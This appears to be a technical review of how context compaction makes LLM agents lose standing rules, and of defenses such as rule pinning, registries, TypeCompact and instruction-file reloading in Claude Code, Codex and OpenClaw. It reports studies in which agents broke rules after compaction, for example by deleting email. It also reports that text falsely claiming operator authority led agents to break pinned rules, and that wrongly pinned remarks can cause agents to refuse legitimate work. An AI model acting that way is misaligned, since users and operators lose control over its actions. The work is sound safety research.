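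Effective retention can't always be calculated. Wang and colleagues don't give it for GPT-5.4-mini's summaries because gpt-oss-120b, which answered the questions, couldn't read the uncompacted 220,000-token histories. They don't give it for the GitHub constraints either, because the agents had those constraints in view while they worked, and deleting a constraint from the history doesn't remove its influence on what the agent did after seeing it. The formula is also of little use for a rule that the agent would follow anyway, since the denominator is then close to zero.

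### Removing and restoring the rule in one summary

Even with all four conditions, the compacted context differs from the full one in many ways besides the missing rule. The summary may have lost other warnings, or made the forbidden request look like the obvious next step. Chen controlled for this by changing only the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary without it, and in none when given the same summary with the rule put back. It also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length is an unlikely explanation, although that context is short for an agent.

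This is the cleanest evidence that a missing rule can cause a violation, but it comes from a single model, and Chen doesn't state the number of runs in the main text. It also doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because GLM-5.1's own summaries usually kept the rule and Chen had to construct the failure.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with more runs in the inbox experiment. They restarted each session twice from the same summary and mailbox, once with the rule repeated in the first message after compaction and once without it. The agent deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions without the reminder and 13 of 100 with it, so restoring the rule prevented more than half of the violations. The 100 sessions come from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would.

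### Swapping summarizers and agents

If the missing rule causes violations, they should depend on which model wrote the summary, even when a different model acts on it. Chen tested this by pairing three summarizers with three agents on the five company policies. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Summarizer | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
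|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's summaries kept violations low for every agent. GLM, which seemed immune in the main test, broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek or Claude. Its apparent immunity evidently came from how it summarizes.

The choice of summarizer affects the violation rate more than the choice of agent, but a cautious agent still prevents some violations. Averaged over the table, changing the summarizer moves the rate by about 51 percentage points, and changing the agent moves it by about 26. With DeepSeek as the summarizer, the rate ranged from 93% when DeepSeek was also the agent to 33% when Claude was. Chen concludes that violations follow the summarizer and not the agent, which goes too far in ruling out the agent.

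Each cell holds only 15 runs, so one run moves a figure by almost seven percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33% figure is about 15 to 58%. Pooling the rows gives 45 runs for each summarizing model. Agents broke the rule in about 4 of those runs with GLM's summaries, 24 with Claude's and 27 with DeepSeek's. GLM's advantage is too large to put down to chance, but the small difference between Claude and DeepSeek could easily be chance. The figures are higher than in the main test partly because Chen left out the four rules that models tend to follow without being told.

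### Grading by program and by judge model

A program can check many violations exactly, as Chen's grader does with tool calls. Judge models are worse at this. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a grader that used such checks with a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, on more than 2,000 agent runs. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations, although it had the full conversation, every tool call and the grader's source code. When it was also given the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

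Other rules, such as "Pause for review between phases", have no forbidden string to search for, so someone has to interpret what the agent did. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judge models are also weak at this when it compared their verdicts with those of human annotators on 200 cases. The models agreed well with the annotators on whether an agent had read certain files or damaged its environment, but struggled to tell whether it had followed instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. Process instructions are among the rules that summaries lose most often, so the violations most relevant to compaction are also among the hardest to grade.

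*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to check whatever they can verify directly and a judge model for cases that depend on meaning, which is a sensible compromise. The judge isn't shown which experimental condition a run belongs to, so it can't favor the defense. The paper counts only actions that the agent carried out as violations. For a test of compaction, it would be better to record blocked attempts as well, since an agent told not to email outsiders has failed to follow the rule if it tries to, even if a permission check stops it.

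Checking whether a summary kept a rule nearly always requires a judge, because the summary can restate the rule in any wording. Researchers often report how well two graders agree as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Study | Graders | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,985 summaries | 98.5%, kappa 0.93 |
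| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Claude Sonnet 5 and a human | 110 summaries | Kappa 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the rule |
| Salle and colleagues, SWE-chat | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 269 constraints | 88.8%, kappa 0.68 |
| Chen | Three judge models, in pairs | 81 compactions | 62 to 83% |

Agreement is highest where the judge looks for an explicit statement of a known rule. It drops in SWE-chat, where a summary may only imply the constraint. The 88.8% agreement there also overstates how reliable the judges are, because most constraints survived, and two judges who nearly always answered "preserved" would agree most of the time. On ProgramBench, in 16 of the 21 disagreements the judge marked a rule as preserved and the human didn't, so the true losses may be somewhat higher than reported.

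One of Chen's three judges marked every summary as having dropped the rule, so its verdicts were useless. Nobody would have noticed without a second judge to compare it with. The main result held under a majority vote of the judges. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it survived and in 40% of the 63 runs where it didn't.

### Multiple-choice questions and real actions

CONPACT mostly measures compliance by asking the agent to choose between two responses, such as showing the user a draft email or sending it. To check whether these choices match real behavior, Wang and colleagues took six of their 15 rules, gave the model working tool definitions and let it respond freely. After compaction, the model complied in 49% of cases on the multiple-choice version and 32% when it could act. With the rule restored, those figures rose to 97% and 99.7%. The multiple-choice version had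 therefore understated the harm from losing a rule.

Effective retention fell from 11.2% to 5.5% in the free version. GPT-5.4, the judge, couldn't classify some responses, so the 5.5% could be anywhere from −9.4% to 8.5%, depending on how one counts them. Little of the rule's effect remained in either version.

Studies without compaction also find that what a model writes is a poor guide to what it does. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, properly refused prompts in a text-only setting but had substantial violation rates on the same prompts once they had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a model refuses in its text to reveal patient records while its tool call requests them. Asking an agent after compaction whether it remembers the ban on the production database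 therefore tests retention at most. A test of compliance needs to give the agent a task that makes querying that database tempting, and a connection that appears to work.

The forbidden action also has to be feasible, or the agent may hold back for reasons unrelated to the rule. Chen puts all the necessary details in the final request, so an agent can't appear obedient merely because it lacked an address. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) separately varies whether an action is allowed and whether it is possible.

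## Pinning rules outside the summarized text

Pinning a rule means that the harness puts its exact text into every new context, so the rule doesn't depend on the quality of the summary. An operator can write the rule into a system prompt that the harness never summarizes, or the harness can copy rules from the conversation into a protected record and append that record after each compaction. The system prompt is simpler, but it contains only rules written before the session began. A protected record can also hold rules that a user gives mid-session, provided something recognizes them as rules.

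### Rules in the system prompt

In Chen's channel test, compaction raised violations by 33 to 50 points for rules that arrived outside the system prompt, but did not raise them for rules in it. The lack of increase was nearly guaranteed because the harness kept the system message whole. The increases for other channels are more informative, since an operator could avoid a 45-point rise in violations by moving a policy from a memory entry to the system prompt without rewording it.

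Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded runs from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and found a similar pattern. Each replay placed a policy either in protected system or agent state or among the task's ordinary messages, then added increasing amounts of text. The protected policy survived at every level. Depending on the framework's context manager, the policy in ordinary messages disappeared, was weakened, or survived only because the context went over its limit. The original runs had never overflowed, so the replays don't show how often real agents run short of context space.

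Simulated workloads gave the same result. Once the text exceeded the available space, truncation and rolling summaries lost the policy in 7 of 10 moderate cases and all 10 severe ones, while static pinning never lost it.

An operator still has to confirm that the harness preserves system messages. Microsoft documents that its framework does, but a custom harness may not. The bigger limitation is that many people who give rules can't edit the system prompt. The developer in the example session put the ban on touching the production database in a message, so a harness that protects only the system prompt would send it to the summarizer with everything else.

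### Constraint Pinning

Chen's own defense, Constraint Pinning, covers rules from any channel. The harness copies each rule into a buffer that the summarizer does not process. After every compaction, it inserts the buffered rules word for word, then checks that the new context still implies each of them. Even after an exact copy, this check could catch the loss of a rule in a later trimming step, such as the emergency truncation at the end of Microsoft's example pipeline.

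In the main test, none of the seven models broke a pinned rule, whereas they broke rules in 30% of runs after ordinary compaction. The larger test with five models also had no violations, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate was 1.4%. Pinning also worked with all four compaction methods Chen tried, including the one that drops the oldest turns.

The pinned policy took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It doesn't take up more space as the session gets longer, because each new copy replaces the one that compaction removed.

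A defense can reach zero violations by making the agent refuse everything, so Chen also tested seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. With pinning, three models completed 99% of 84 such requests and wrongly refused the rest. With the rule in the full, uncompacted context, they completed 90% and refused the rest. Chen suggests that an explicit pinned rule helps the agent separate permitted from forbidden actions. The pinned condition also had a shorter context because of compaction, which could also explain the improvement.

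Chen compared pinning with a warning prompt that marks text from outside sources as untrusted but can't restore a rule the summary has dropped. Violations after compaction were 40% with no defense, 43% with the warning prompt, and zero with either pinning or the system prompt.

These results show how well pinning works once the right text is in the buffer. Finding that text was easy in ConstraintRot because each session has a turn that states the policy. Chen limits the method to rules that the harness can extract verbatim, but in a real conversation a rule may appear in the middle of a long message about something else.

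### CONPACT's extractor

Wang and colleagues built and tested the missing step, using a small model to find rules as the user gives them. They used Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters) without extra training. The model runs after every user message and keeps a list of the rules, called a registry.

For each message, the extractor receives the message itself, the agent's previous reply and the existing registry. It may use the reply only to work out what a phrase like "do that going forward" refers to, and it uses the registry to avoid recording the same rule twice. It never reads tool output.

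According to the prompt, most messages contain no standing rule, and an instruction counts as one only if it would clearly still apply even after the user moved on to an unrelated question several turns later. The extractor skips uncertain cases, instructions for the current task and one-off corrections. For each rule it finds, it records a one-sentence version and copies a short piece of the user's text as evidence. After each compaction, the harness appends the registry to the summary.

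The table shows results for the three CONPACT settings, averaged over six compactors. The last column gives compliance when the researchers put the original rule back, which is the upper bound in the effective retention formula.

| Setting | Rules kept by the summary | Rules kept by the registry | Compliance with summary only | Compliance with registry | Compliance with rule restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
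| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |

The registry raised compliance by about 40 points in every setting and brought it within 2.2 points of the upper bound. In the research setting, compliance slightly exceeded the bound, probably because of noise.

The extractor's main advantage over a good summarizer is consistency. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept slightly more rules than the extractor in the research setting, but very few in chat. The extractor does nearly the same task in both settings, because it reads one user message at a time, no matter how long the history is.

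Losses also don't build up from round to round, as they do with summaries. The extractor processes each rule only once, when the user gives it, and later compactions don't change the registry. If 90% of rules enter the registry, 90% will still be there after ten rounds.

Extraction takes little time. It took 0.03 seconds for a 100,000-token research history, which has only one user message. Chat histories average 257 user messages and took up to 12.93 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per message. A harness that runs the extractor after each message would spread this time across the session.

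Three features of the test probably make the results look better than they would be in ordinary use:

- CONPACT's default wording starts each rule with "For the rest of this session", which announces the very persistence that the extractor looks for. Users often just say "don't touch X".
- The reported extractor results cover the 15 inserted rules but not the constraints from GitHub issues.
- The compliance question comes straight after the compaction, with the registry immediately before it. In a working session, up to a whole context window of new text may separate the agent from the rule before the next compaction, and agents sometimes break rules that are still in view.

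The extractor also rewords each rule once before the registry stores it, and the harness then preserves that version exactly. For example, "Don't email the client until legal has signed off on the draft" could become "Don't email the client without legal approval", which omits what legal has to approve. Storing the user's full sentence would avoid this but use a few more tokens.

### TypeCompact

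Zerhoudi and colleagues designed TypeCompact for instruction files and other stored knowledge. It doesn't ask a model to write a summary that includes the rules. It sorts the text first and then gives each type of item its own treatment:

1. **Classify.** A classifier labels each item as a constraint, a procedure, a belief (a statement of fact), a preference or an episode (a record of something that happened).
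2. **Keep.** Constraints and procedures stay exactly as written. Beliefs and preferences get shorter, and a placeholder can replace an episode.
3. **Verify.** A program extracts a key phrase from each constraint, such as the negation and its object, and looks for it in the output. If the phrase is missing, the program restores the original text.
4. **Declare the result unsafe.** If the constraints and procedures don't fit in the available space, the algorithm returns "Unsafe" in place of a compacted text.

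The last step matters most for safety because an ordinary summarizer always returns something that looks usable. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested TypeCompact on configurations in which constraints and procedures made up more than 40% of the text, with a target of half the original length. It returned "Unsafe" for 28% of them and kept every constraint in the rest. When the researchers removed the verifier, the compacted versions of the same configurations looked complete but had lost an average of 57% of the constraints they should have kept.

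Across the whole sample, TypeCompact kept 100% of labeled constraints at half the original length, 95% at a quarter and 80% at a tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code's /compact command kept 53%, 39% and 24%. Over five rounds, TypeCompact's figure settled at 96%, while Sonnet's fell to 10%.

TypeCompact's 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only items that their classifier had labeled as constraints, and TypeCompact keeps those by design. A safety rule misclassified as a preference wouldn't be counted. Another method, which selects items by a single usefulness score and doesn't protect any type, kept 99% of constraints at half length, 75% at a quarter and 43% at a tenth. Protecting constraints therefore made a clear difference only at the two shorter lengths.

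Human annotators judged that TypeCompact had preserved 86% of a sample of items, compared with 91% by the automatic test.

Most of the computation happens before compaction. The default classifier labels each item with one call to GPT-5.4-mini, which takes about 0.9 seconds, and the harness can reuse the label in every later round. Compaction then needs no model call, whereas /compact took 74 seconds per configuration at half length.

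Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested agents' behavior, with mixed results. In 200 medical scenarios, agents chose correctly between refusing and proceeding in 97% of cases with TypeCompact, 92.5% with a summary by Sonnet and 98% with truncation, which keeps only the first part of the policy. These scenarios therefore don't show that classifying items works better than truncation. In simulated airline customer service, agents completed 26.5% of tasks with TypeCompact, 15.4% with truncation and 34.2% with the full policy. TypeCompact did better than truncation there with slightly less text, but task completion only indirectly measures whether an agent follows its rules.

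### SafeContext and ControlCapsule

Chen compares Constraint Pinning to SafeContext, a design from an earlier version of Santos-Grueiro's paper that also pins trusted rules. The current version presents a broader design called ControlCapsule, which treats a rule as a record with fields such as who must follow it, which action and object it covers, and under what conditions. For the ban on deleting release files before verification, the record would name the files and the verification step. This protects against the agent applying the rule to the wrong files, which can happen even when the rule is copied word for word.

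ControlCapsule sets aside part of the context for rules, so that large amounts of tool output can't crowd them out. Before each model call, the harness checks that the complete set of applicable rules fits in this space, and stops if it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro calls this failing closed, and it serves the same purpose as TypeCompact's "Unsafe" result. Once the model proposes an action, a separate program checks it against the structured rules.

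A simpler method than this design is to copy every active rule into the context exactly, after checking that they all fit. That method also preserved the policy in every simulated workload, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that this design beats it. The paper treats it as the baseline that any more complex design has to beat. A developer could reasonably start with the simpler method and add structured fields only for rules whose conditions are easy to confuse.

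### How much room the rules need

One rule of 47 tokens costs almost nothing, but an agent may have hundreds of rules, and they share the context with everything else. Santos-Grueiro starts from the space that is really available:

**usable space = context window − fixed text − space reserved for the reply**

The fixed text here includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the current request. Suppose the developer's agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, with 25,000 for fixed text and 15,000 for the reply. That leaves 160,000 usable tokens. At 47 tokens each, 100 pinned rules would take up 4,700 tokens, or about 3% of the usable space. A thousand rules would take up 47,000 tokens, or 29%. The agent would still work, but with only 113,000 tokens left, the harness would have to compact roughly 40% more often.

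A small model runs out of room much earlier. If its window is 16,000 tokens, with 8,000 taken by fixed text and 2,000 by the reply, 6,000 are left. A hundred pinned rules would reduce that to 1,300 for the summary and all new work, but Anthropic's example summary alone takes two or three thousand.

Zerhoudi and colleagues call the point at which the protected text stops fitting the minimum safe budget:

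**minimum safe budget = total length of all constraints and procedures**

Protecting procedures as well as constraints makes the minimum length of the compacted text much higher. In the annotated sample, 12.3% of items were constraints and 28.7% were procedures. If all items were equally long, protecting both would take up 41% of the original length, which fits when the text is compacted to half its length but not to a quarter. Protecting only the constraints would take up 12.3%, which fits in a quarter but not in a tenth.

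The measured results roughly match this arithmetic. TypeCompact kept 71% of procedures at a quarter of the original length and 47% at a tenth. The algorithm should return "Unsafe" for a text that has lost protected items, so these figures apparently include outputs that the researchers cut to length before scoring. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that constraints and procedures exceeded 40% of the text in only 1.4% of configurations, which is hard to reconcile with the 41% unless those items tend to be much shorter than the rest.

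Below the minimum safe budget, the operator has to use a model with a larger window, remove some rules, or let the harness stop. Asking a model to shorten the rules would again risk dropping or changing them, which pinning is supposed to prevent.

Another option is to load only the rules that could apply. The model's next action isn't known in advance, so Santos-Grueiro has the harness include every rule that might apply to any tool available for the request. An agent with tools for email, payments and databases needs the rules for all three. Removing the payment tool for a task that involves no payments would free the space the payment rules occupy.

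Zerhoudi and colleagues split a large body of knowledge into parts and copy into each part every rule that applies to it. In a test on 200 configurations, splitting by section heading left at least one item without its rule in 40% of them. Copying the rules into each part removed these failures and increased the amount of text by 14.5% on average. Most configurations needed no extra text, but the worst one more than tripled in size.

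An agent might also overlook one rule among many, even if they all fit. Chen pinned the relevant rule together with 15 unrelated ones and still saw no violations in 60 runs. That is reassuring for 16 rules, but it doesn't show what would happen with several hundred.

### Rules that the record misses

The registry missed between 5 and 10% of rules overall, and it missed the most important type more often. Action rules, Wang and colleagues' term for rules about what the agent may do, had the lowest average retention at 88.2%, compared with 97.1% for preferences. In chat, the registry caught only 82.7% of action rules.

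The summary may still include a rule that the registry misses. The registry missed 11.8% of action rules on average, and the Claude Code summaries in SWE-chat dropped 36.8% of scope exclusions. If these errors were independent, a harness using both would lose about 4% of such rules at the next compaction (0.118 × 0.368), instead of more than a third. But both models may well miss an oddly worded rule, and a rule that exists only in the summary could be dropped at any later compaction.

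Rules are sometimes missed because of their grammar. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules in four forms. When asked directly for an item's type, GPT-5.4-mini recognized every rule phrased as a command, a condition or a passive sentence, but only 62% of those phrased as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Hand-written text patterns recognized none of the plain statements.

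Statements that imply a rule without giving an order are common in some fields. They made up about half of the safety sentences that Zerhoudi and colleagues sampled from US drug labels, and 61% of a small set of contract clauses. In a coding session, the equivalent might be "customers are using that database right now".

Their default classifier, SafetyMargin, asks a different question. It estimates how much more likely an unsafe action would become if the item were missing:

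**margin = largest increase in the chance that an action is unsafe when the item is removed**

An item with a margin above 0.5 counts as a constraint. The allergy qualifies because an agent that doesn't know about it might prescribe the wrong drug. This approach raised recognition of plain statements from 62% to 90%, but lowered it by 4 to 10 points for the other forms. In the medical scenarios, it still missed nine items.

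Some rules are never stated, so there is no sentence to classify. If a user twice undoes the agent's changes to a configuration file without comment, a careful colleague would stop editing that file. Chen puts implicit rules outside the scope of Constraint Pinning. The CONPACT extractor would also miss this one because it records only what the user's messages express.

One possible response is to treat doubtful cases as rules, as TypeCompact does. CONPACT's extractor discards them instead. Treating them as rules seems better for prohibitions, but the evidence is thin. In a 200-item test, the version that treated doubtful items as constraints found 90% of the constraints and the version that didn't found 93%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zerhoudi and colleagues also suggest that a person review the flagged constraints once. Showing users the registry would help too, because they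 are the most likely to notice a missing rule.

### Rules that change

A pinned rule stays in force until something removes it, which is a problem if the user changes their mind. Wang and colleagues define a standing rule as one that lasts until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends, but the registry workflow they describe only adds entries.

Two of CONPACT's rules show how this could go wrong. One is to run commands without asking for confirmation, and the other is to show each command and wait for approval. A user might well give the first at the start of a session and the second after the agent makes a mistake. The registry would then contain both, and every compaction would restore both without marking the first as cancelled. The benchmark doesn't test this because each history contains only one rule.

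Narrowing a rule is harder still. If the developer says, "You can read from the production database for this bug, but don't write to it," the extractor might skip this as an instruction for the current task or mistake it for a repeat of the original ban. The registry would still hold the full ban, and the exception would exist only in the conversation. After the next compaction, the agent might refuse to read data it needs. Santos-Grueiro counts making a rule stricter than the user intended as a loss of usefulness, not a security failure. The reverse error is more dangerous because an outdated permission to act without confirmation would remove a safeguard for the rest of the session.

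*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a more careful way to handle changes to the user's instructions. The harness records which part of the instructions each permission depends on. When the user revises one part, the harness revokes only the permissions that depended on it. In the study the paper cites, this improved both safety and task success with three models on two tasks.

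They also cite evidence from agent memory. After stored facts had reversed, memories that only accumulated entries did worse than no memory, while revoking contradicted entries kept accuracy up. This evidence concerns facts rather than rules, but a rule registry that only grows also keeps outdated entries.

An instruction like "Don't action until I tell you to" applies only until the user gives approval, and approval to delete one batch of emails shouldn't cover the next. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can use a single approval several times. They recommend storing approvals outside the prompt, with a count of how often the agent has used each one. The harness can then refuse a second use even if the summary omits the first.

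This suggests that a registry of rules should store more than their text, such as the message each rule came from, what it covers, when it ends and whether a later entry replaces it. The harness would then append only the rules still in force. Wang and colleagues' extractor already saves a short quotation as evidence, which is part of what such a record would need.

### Text wrongly recorded as a rule

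Pinning a rule also preserves any mistake made in recording it. If the harness records an ordinary remark as a standing rule, later summaries won't remove it, and the agent may keep refusing legitimate work.

The published figures for the registry provide little evidence about this risk. Retention counts how many of the inserted rules the extractor found, so it would be just as high if the registry had also filled up with remarks that weren't rules. This kind of error has been measured for classifiers of instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini's labels with a human annotator's and found that the model identified 88% of the constraints, but 23% of the items it labeled as constraints were something else. Such an error mostly wastes space in TypeCompact, because the item was in the file anyway, but in a conversation it could turn a passing comment into a permanent rule.

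CONPACT's extractor takes rules only from user messages, which keeps instructions on web pages out of the registry. Text from emails and documents can still enter when users paste it into their messages. The extractor also ignores legitimate rules from other channels, such as a contribution policy that the agent finds in a repository. Chen's channel test shows that compaction removes the effect of these rules too.

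TypeCompact accepts text from every source but weights it by origin. It multiplies the classifier's confidence that an item is a constraint by 1.5 for system text, 1.25 for developer text, 1.0 for user text, 0.75 for tool output and 0.6 for retrieved documents. With a threshold of, say, 0.5, an item with a confidence of 0.7 would be protected in a system prompt, where it would score 1.05, but not in a retrieved document, where it would score 0.42. The weights make false entries from outside sources less likely, but a confidently worded sentence in a document can still pass.

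Memory entries are a particular problem because they can lose their source. Shah and Kathrotia report that when agents merged their stored memories in tests, the merged memory kept a claim but dropped the limits its source placed on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A suggestion from a web page could then look like a settled instruction. Storing a label with each memory that records its authority eliminated the unauthorized actions that followed. A harness that pins rules from memory would need the same labels, or it could permanently protect text that no one with authority wrote.

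Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording rules from trusted user messages before the agent reads anything from outside, so that nothing it reads later can alter the list. After each compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains every rule on the list, and a fixed program blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. Their test included 120 runs with several kinds of faults that they had designed themselves. Checks without a model caught 91.7% of the faulty runs, missing only cases in which a paraphrase had dropped a rule, and the full system caught 98.3%. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how well the model check finds real losses or what it costs.

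Text that falsely claims operator authority can still lead agents to break a correctly pinned rule, because a model can't verify authority that exists only as text in its context. This happened in 17% of Chen's runs, or 10% when a label stated the rule's source. Chen concludes that genuine rule changes need a trusted channel outside the conversation, and calls this the main open problem for pinning. A harness could accept changes to operator rules only through a settings page or another authenticated control. A user's own rules are harder to handle this way, since people give and withdraw them in the same conversation that the agent is reading.

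## Re-reading instruction files after compaction

Many coding agents take their standing instructions from text files in the project, and the harness can read those files again whenever it compacts the context. The rules are already in a known place, so the harness doesn't need a model like CONPACT's extractor to find them in the conversation. Whether a rule returns to the context still depends on which file it is in, how long that file is and sometimes what the agent does after compaction.

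### What Claude Code reloads

Claude Code's instruction files are named CLAUDE.md. At launch, Claude Code loads the one in the directory where the user starts the session, along with any in the directories above it, and joins them into one text. Nested CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories load only after the agent reads, writes or edits another file there. A path-scoped rule is a short file with a pattern, such as "all TypeScript files in the API folder", and it loads when the agent touches a matching file.

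This saves space, but nested files and path-scoped rules become part of the message history, which compaction summarizes. If a rule must survive compaction, Anthropic advises removing its path pattern or moving it to the CLAUDE.md in the project's root directory. The table combines Anthropic's English documentation from October and November 2026 with a more detailed Japanese edition from July, *コンテキストウィンドウを探索する* ("Explore the context window").

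| Text | After compaction | Documented in |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged, since it isn't part of the history | July 2026 |
| Project-root CLAUDE.md | Read again from disk | October 2026 |
| Rules without a path pattern | Read again from disk | July 2026 |
| Notes the agent saved for itself (auto memory) | Read again from disk | July 2026 |
| Nested CLAUDE.md files and path-scoped rules | Summarized, then loaded again when the agent touches a matching file | October and November 2026 |
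| Skills the agent has used | Returned, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total | July 2026 |
| List of available skills | Not returned | July 2026 |
| Project files the agent has read or edited | Up to five returned, most recently modified first; only the path if over 5,000 tokens | November 2026 |
| Instructions given only in conversation | Kept only if the summary includes them | October 2026 |

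A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task, such as deploying a service. Claude Code shortens a long skill by keeping the beginning, so a skill that ends with "ask before deploying to production" would lose that line first. Five skills of the maximum size fill the allowance, and a sixth would push out the least recently used one.

The reloaded CLAUDE.md is also less authoritative than a system prompt. Claude Code delivers it as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. To prevent actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends hooks, which can block them in code.

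A mistake in a path pattern can keep a rule out of the context entirely. For example, a pattern with an unmatched square bracket is invalid and matches nothing, so a rule with only that pattern would never load. But if Claude Code can't parse the settings block that contains the pattern, it loads the rule for every file, which is safer.

### A nested rule that comes back too late

Suppose the billing team has put its database rule in a nested file, services/billing/CLAUDE.md. Under this rule, agents may run migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) on the staging copy but never on production. A developer starts Claude Code in the repository's root directory and asks it to move the billing service to the new payments library.

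| What happens | Is the rule in the context? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code starts and loads the root CLAUDE.md | No |
| The agent opens the invoice code in services/billing | Yes, the nested file loads into the message history |
| The context fills after two hours and Claude Code compacts it | Only if the summary restates the rule |
| Claude Code reads the root CLAUDE.md and up to five recent files again | Unclear |
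| The agent sees "run the migration" in the summary and runs a script from the root directory | Only if the summary restated it or the previous step reloaded it |
| The migration fails and the agent reopens the invoice code | Yes, but the command has already run |

The fourth row is unclear because Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude Code's re-reading of recent files triggers the nested rules for those files. If it does, the rules for a folder the agent has just edited would probably reload at once. Even then, five files may not cover every folder the agent has worked in.

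Running the migration script probably doesn't load the nested instruction file. A shell command can load it, but Anthropic's examples are commands that display a single file. The agent can therefore act on a folder without opening any of the files in it.

The same gap exists before the agent first opens a file in the folder. It is more dangerous after compaction because the summary gives the agent enough detail to continue without rereading the code. The summary may well include the pending migration, since the Japanese edition lists pending tasks and current work among the things it keeps, along with the user's requests, technical concepts, files and errors. It does not list rules.

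A developer may not notice that the rule is missing. Claude Code's /context command lists the memory files loaded at launch, but not nested ones. The terminal shows a line when a nested file loads, so the only visible sign of a problem is that this line hasn't reappeared since the compaction.

Moving the rule to the root file means it is re-read after compaction, but makes that file longer. In the sample session in Anthropic's Japanese edition, the project's CLAUDE.md is 1,800 tokens and two path-scoped rules are 380 and 290, so moving both would lengthen the root file by 37%. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because models follow longer files less reliably. A sensible compromise is to move only the prohibitions and leave build commands and style rules in the nested files.

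### How Codex handles AGENTS.md

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads instruction files called AGENTS.md. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex finds and joins these files at the start of a run but doesn't mention compaction. Most of the missing information is in Codex's open-source code.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, January 2026) explains that Codex places "user instructions" from several sources in a user message before the conversation begins. Compaction replaces that message along with the rest of the input, so Codex has to add the instructions again afterwards.

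*Inside the Scaffold* (April 2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes two ways Codex re-inserts its initial context after compaction. If Codex compacts before a user's turn, it clears its record of the context it has already sent, which makes it insert the full initial context on that turn. If it reaches the context limit while using tools, it inserts the initial context immediately, above the last user message. The study says this position matches the model's training.

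Two undated code changes support this account. One, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex repository, covers the manual /compact command. After the command runs, the new history contains only the summary, and Codex clears the same record. The other, to Codex's *core* component, keeps the AGENTS.md text among the messages that make up the initial context. Together they are good evidence that Codex puts that text back into context before the agent acts again.

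It isn't clear whether Codex reads AGENTS.md from disk again after compaction. According to OpenAI, Codex builds its set of instructions once per run, and a user whose instructions look out of date should restart it. This suggests that Codex reinserts the text it loaded at the start. If so, the harness holds the master copy during the run, which makes the method closer to pinning than to Claude Code's re-reading. Editing or deleting AGENTS.md during a run would then have no effect until the next run.

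Codex also treats nested files differently, searching only from the project root down to the directory where the user started it. An agent that starts in the root directory would not automatically load the billing team's rule at any point in the session, so there is no automatically loaded copy for compaction to remove. An agent that starts in services/billing has the rule from the beginning and should get it back after every compaction.

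### Selected sections in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, can restore only selected parts of a file. After compaction, its April 2026 source code reads AGENTS.md from disk and extracts two sections, "Session Startup" and "Red Lines" (OpenClaw, 2026). It then adds a note for the agent that the summary is "a hint, NOT a substitute" for its startup sequence.

By default, the two sections together can have at most 1,800 characters, or roughly 450 tokens. The code puts the startup section first and cuts from the end, so a long startup routine can leave no room for the red lines.

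A small difference in a heading can also cause the rules to be left out. The code matches headings exactly, except for capitalization, and tries the older names "Every Session" and "Safety" only if it finds neither of the new ones. A half-updated file with sections called "Session Startup" and "Safety" would restore the startup routine but not the safety rules. If the file is missing, the function returns nothing.

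This feature was on by default in April. By September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, it ran only if the operator listed the sections to restore. An operator who had relied on the old default could lose the feature after an update. According to the same documentation, OpenClaw loads some workspace files as startup context, so AGENTS.md may still reach the agent that way.

### What a file adds to pinning

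The main advantage of a file over a record inside the harness is that people can read, discuss and correct it. A team can keep CLAUDE.md under version control, so its history shows who changed a rule and when, and colleagues can review a change before it takes effect. CONPACT's registry, by contrast, contains a small model's interpretation of what one user said, and other people may never see it.

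If a developer rewrites an ambiguous rule in the root CLAUDE.md during a long run, Claude Code will have the new wording after the next compaction at the latest. With Codex, the developer would probably have to restart the agent to apply the change.

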